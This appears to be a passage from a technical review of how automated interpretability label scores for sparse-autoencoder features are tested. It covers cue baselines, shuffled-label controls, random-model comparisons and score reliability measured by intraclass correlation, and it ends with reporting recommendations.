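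Chen found two more cues in data for simulation scoring. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 snippets to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is on the middle token in 91% of activating snippets. OpenAI's published test sets for GPT-2 XL list each neuron's five strongest passages first. The table compares a simple rule for each cue with a model given the labels. The first row gives balanced accuracy, and the others give correlations.

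| Test set | Cue | Rule | Rule's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, fuzzing | Number of marks | Yes, unless the count is that of a silent passage | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, simulation | Position of the peak | Predict 1 on the middle token and 0 elsewhere | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| OpenAI, simulation | Order of the passages | Predict 1 throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

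The second row shows Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The last row shows GPT-4, which was not given the order of the passages and so can't have used this cue, but it still scored lower than a rule with no information about individual tokens.

### Credit for the passage and credit for the token

A simulator can get a good correlation by predicting which passages activate a unit, even if it can't predict which tokens do. Suppose the four tokens of "the Golden Gate Bridge" have activations of 0, 0, 4 and 8, and the four tokens of a passage about pizza all have activations of 0. A simulator that predicts 5 on every token of the first passage and 0 on every token of the second gets a correlation of 0.54.

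Chen uses a standard identity to separate the two kinds of credit:

$$r = r_w \sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat{B})} + r_b \sqrt{B\hat{B}}$$

Here $B$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat{B}$ is the same share for the predictions. $r_b$ is the correlation between the passages' true and predicted averages. To get $r_w$, the researcher subtracts each passage's average from its tokens' values and correlates what remains. In the example, the predictions never vary within a passage, so $\hat{B}$ is 1 and the first term is zero. The averages match perfectly, so $r_b$ is 1 and the score is the square root of $B$, which is $\sqrt{0.29} \approx 0.54$.

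On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, a prediction that gave every token its passage's true average activation would score 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. Jev scored 0.197 on the same neurons with the same labels. Of its 0.037 lead over GPT-4, 0.027 came from differences between passages and 0.010 from differences within them. Jev's apparent advantage as a simulator therefore came mostly from telling passages apart, which detection tests with much less compute.

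A label should get credit for identifying the right passages, and Chen doesn't treat the second term as an error. But a researcher who uses simulation to test predictions about tokens should report the first term separately.

### Whether scorers use the cues

The data can contain a cue that a scorer doesn't rely on. To test for reliance, Chen gave the silent passages marks that followed the same pattern as those in firing passages. The counting rule fell to 0.499, no better than guessing. Llama 3.1 70b had scored 0.861 on the original items when Chen ran it locally. Its score changed by −0.001 on the altered items, so its accuracy evidently did not depend on the mark cues.

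Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used the position of the marks. It accepted firing passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked. Llama accepted such passages only about 4 points less often, and that difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that Gemini's drop was not simply due to the passages being harder to judge.

Training a scorer on items with cues might be riskier. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's snippets with and without labels, and the version trained without labels scored 83% as high as the version trained with them. However, the version trained with labels lost more than half its score when the label was blank, so it had learned to use the labels.

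Chen also tested whether the position cue changes the ranking of features. Jev scored 49 features on Neuronpedia's snippets and again on new 64-token passages in which the peak could be anywhere. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The snippet scores had a lower correlation, 0.51, with the scores of the middle-token rule. By a criterion Chen set in advance, these results did not show that the cue had harmed the ranking.

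The test would probably have missed real harm, though. When Chen planted a position cue in half of 43 features, the criterion did not detect it in any of the 200 trials. Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on the new passages, but a separate experiment indicated that the passages' length caused the drop, not centring. In one published comparison of Gemma 2 9b autoencoders with 131,000 and 16,000 features, matching the marks changed the 0.03 gap in fuzzing scores by only 0.004.

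A fuzzing score of 0.84 on these items is therefore weak evidence that a label is good, while the published rankings may still be right. Chen recommends four checks for future tests:

1. Report the score of the best label-free rule on the same items.
2. Cut passages at random positions around the peak, and begin each one with the model's start-of-text marker. Without this marker, the first token took a median of 84% of the autoencoder's total activation.
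3. Choose the marks in silent passages so that they follow the same distribution as those in firing passages.
4. Report the within-passage part of every simulation score.

### Another unit's label

The label-free rules test only the cues a researcher has thought of. A shuffled-label control can catch others. The scorer judges the same passages twice, once with the unit's own label and once with a label from another unit. If the score comes from anything other than the label, it should stay about the same with the other unit's label.

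On the new 64-token passages, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the right label and 0.013 with a shuffled one. The right label scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.194 with the right label and 0.019 with a shuffled one. In both cases, almost all of the score depended on the label. Chen counts a score as evidence about a label only if the right label beats the best label-free rule and the shuffled label does not.

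The control is stricter when the borrowed label comes from a similar unit, as with decoys for human raters. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on OpenVLA's activations, and another model described what the robot was doing when a feature's activation rose. A judge then used each description to predict the feature's activation on new video clips. They tested 12 feature-task pairs and, as a control, also gave the judge another feature's description for the same clips.

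The average AUC was 0.76 with the right description and 0.58 with the borrowed one. These are four of the individual results:

| Feature's own description | AUC with own description | AUC with borrowed description |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying a grasped book towards a desk caddy | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Placing the book in the caddy and letting go | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Swinging an empty arm into the workspace | 0.53 | 0.07 |
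| Approaching a moka pot with an open gripper | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The description of placing the book is accurate, but a description written for another feature predicts this feature's activation nearly as well. A researcher could use the first description to say roughly when the feature fires, but not to distinguish it from other features involved in the same task.

The gap between the two scores can mislead on its own. The description of the empty arm has one of the largest gaps, 0.46, but does little better than guessing. Its gap is large because the borrowed description ranked the clips almost in reverse. For the moka pot feature, the borrowed description did much better than the feature's own.

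With only about 24 clips per combination, each AUC is uncertain by about 0.2. The average gap is 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.24 if only the clips vary. If the choice of features varies too, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.35, which includes zero. Rogers and colleagues therefore treat the individual descriptions as hypotheses.

### Random dictionaries and random models

Other baselines randomise the features being labelled. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B while keeping parts of them at or near random values. Their "soft-frozen" version starts each feature with a random decoder direction and keeps its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or above during training. Its labels averaged 0.87 on a detection test, against 0.90 for the ordinary autoencoder. The test used 200 features from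 each autoencoder and, for each feature, 50 passages that activated it at varying strengths and 50 random passages that did not activate it.

Such a small difference weakens the case that high label scores show an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts, but it doesn't show that the labels are wrong. A detection test depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Since training could change the encoder, the features could have learned real patterns that their labels describe correctly.

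The decoder directions also had more freedom than "slightly" suggests. Suppose $r$ is a feature's random starting direction and $c$ is a concept's direction, both unit vectors. In 2,304 dimensions, they are almost certainly nearly perpendicular. The direction $0.8r + 0.6c$ then satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the concept. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the allowed regions have almost no chance of containing any particular concept's exact direction, but a partial match of this size is always available. They also tried limits of 0.90 and 0.95, and report reconstruction, probing and editing results for them but no label scores.

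Freezing the encoder tests the labels better because it fixes each feature's firing pattern at random, apart from a threshold that training adjusts. Only about 30% of these features scored above 0.7, so the detection test did separate them from ordinary features. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found recognisable patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT, so it is not surprising that some still scored well. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

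In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomised the language model, replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers. They trained ordinary autoencoders on the resulting activations and had Llama 3.1 70b label 100 features from each. In the larger models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores were similar to those for trained models. The gap was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

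A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still processes the same token consistently. An autoencoder can therefore learn a feature that fires on the token "bridge", and the label "the word 'bridge'" would be correct. In a control, Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving every occurrence of a token a new random vector, and fuzzing scores fell to nearly 0.50.

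They also measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models. It was generally lower in random models and did not rise in the same way, so most of their features remained tied to one or a few tokens. A fuzzing score doesn't measure this difference, because a correct label for a single word can score as well as a correct label for an abstract idea.

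Both studies show that a high average label score is poor evidence that a dictionary contains concepts the model learned to use, though neither shows that good scores are false. To make that claim about a dictionary, a researcher needs a random dictionary or model for comparison. Checking whether "the word 'bridge'" describes a particular feature requires other passages and other labels for the same feature.

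### Whether the score comes out the same again

A label that beats every baseline in one test may fail when the test is repeated. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Sinie van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change when researchers repeat a test with different choices. They studied features from Pythia-160M and the multilingual Apertus-8B, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating texts, the explainer and the wording of the label, one at a time.

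They summarise the results with the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across repetitions. If the corresponding standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.06, the ICC is 0.80. If both are 0.12, it is 0.50. By convention, values below 0.50 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. An estimate can be slightly negative when there is no detectable lasting difference between features.

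Each cell gives the result for Pythia first and Apertus second:

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus (4) | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw (5) | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer (2) | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording (4) | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

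Detection was the most stable score overall and fuzzing the least, although fuzzing was the most stable when only the draw changed. Rewording a label without changing its meaning had little effect on simulation and detection scores but often changed the fuzzing score. However, average fuzzing scores in most of these tests were only about 0.53 to 0.57, compared with medians of 0.73 to 0.77 in the work of Paulo and colleagues. Nearly every feature scored close to 0.50, so there were few real differences between features for the ICC to measure. Fuzzing's low overall stability may therefore be due more to the version used here than to fuzzing in general.

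A low ICC between corpora can reflect real differences in the text rather than a fault in the test. For example, a feature for legal language may rightly score well on court documents and poorly on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues also found little agreement between scores on the Pile and C4, and differences in the text are a harder explanation to support there because both are large collections made up mostly or entirely of web text.

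The draw only decides which of a feature's strong examples the researcher uses, so it should not matter. For one Pythia feature, the five draws led to almost identical labels, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. The variation in simulation scores came from the test texts, so checking that the labels agree would not have revealed it.

Tests with very few texts can produce such swings by chance. In detection, the scorer judged ten texts that activated the feature and ten that didn't. If simulation also used 20 texts, a label with a true correlation of 0.3 could easily score anywhere from −0.16 to 0.66. The simulation prompt asked for one number per text instead of one per token, so these figures may not apply to OpenAI's original method.

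### Averages and individual features

Unstable scores are most harmful when researchers use them to select features. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws. Two random sets of ten from 250 features would share 0.4 features on average. For simulation, detection and purity, the overlap between draws was close to this chance level or below it, so the "most interpretable" ten would probably differ from one draw to the next. When only the wording changed, the overlap for detection was about 43 times the chance level.

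Repeating the test is a simple remedy. If the errors in different draws are independent, the reliability of an average over $k$ draws is

$$\frac{k \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

For detection on Pythia, a single draw has an ICC of 0.18. Averaging 14 draws would raise the ICC to 0.75. Reaching the same ICC on Apertus would take about 40 draws.

Averages over many features are more reliable than individual scores because random errors mostly cancel out. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, but its average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Sampling ten texts separately for each of about 240 features should change the average by only a few hundredths, so the draws must have differed in some way that affected many features at once. The ICC for draws counts this shared shift as instability. A rough calculation from the published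 averages and spreads suggests that removing the shift would raise Pythia's simulation ICC from −0.02 to about 0.1, which is still poor.

Van der Ben and colleagues found that these choices together account for more variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder does. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for at least half of the variation and the design for less than 7%. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between papers that used different set-ups, but a weaker reason to distrust a comparison within one paper that holds everything else fixed and averages over hundreds of features.

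Repeatable scores would also not mean that the features themselves are repeatable. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that, in GPT-2, an average of 47 of an autoencoder's 50 most important features had no close match when the autoencoder was retrained from a different random start.

### Whether testing only strong examples lowered the figures

Each draw in this study took ten texts at random from the 100 that activated a feature most strongly, and in the standard set-up the detection test used the top ten. Taking examples from the top of the activation range may have made the scores look less reliable than they would be across the whole range.

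The ICC depends on how much the features' true scores differ, and labels that all fit strong firings may differ mostly on weak ones. If labels tested over the full range have true scores with a standard deviation of 0.12, and each test adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.59. If testing only strong examples halved the standard deviation of the true scores and left the error unchanged, the ICC would fall to 0.26. Simulation scores would be even less repeatable, because a correlation is harder to estimate when most of the activations are similar.

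But weak examples are also more varied, so two draws from the full range might produce less similar labels and larger errors. Taking the same number of texts from each decile would limit this variation. Only repeating the study with such samples could show which effect is larger.

The restriction also affected some features more than others. Of the 258 Pythia features that fired in the Pile sample, 115 passed the activation threshold on fewer than ten of the 10,000 texts. For those features, the 100 strongest texts would cover the whole activation range. If the rest of the 100 were texts that didn't activate the feature, a draw of ten would usually contain at most one that did, which could make scores unstable for a reason unrelated to the label.

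### What to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check to run before interpreting scores. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times, changing only one factor, preferably the draw because it is the easiest to vary. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top-ranked features overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. Passing shows that the scores are consistent enough to compare, but scores from a biased test could also pass if they contain the same error every time.

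They also recommend that every paper report five things:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Its name, size and subject matter |
| Sampling | How many activating examples the test used, and how the researchers chose them |
| Draws | How many independent draws they made |
| Explainer | The model's name and version |
| Stability | At least one measure, such as the ICC or the overlap between top-ranked features |

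The list should also include the scorer, which the study held fixed, and the choice of silent passages. Using harder silent passages, or swapping the explainer and the scorer, reversed some of the results in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*.
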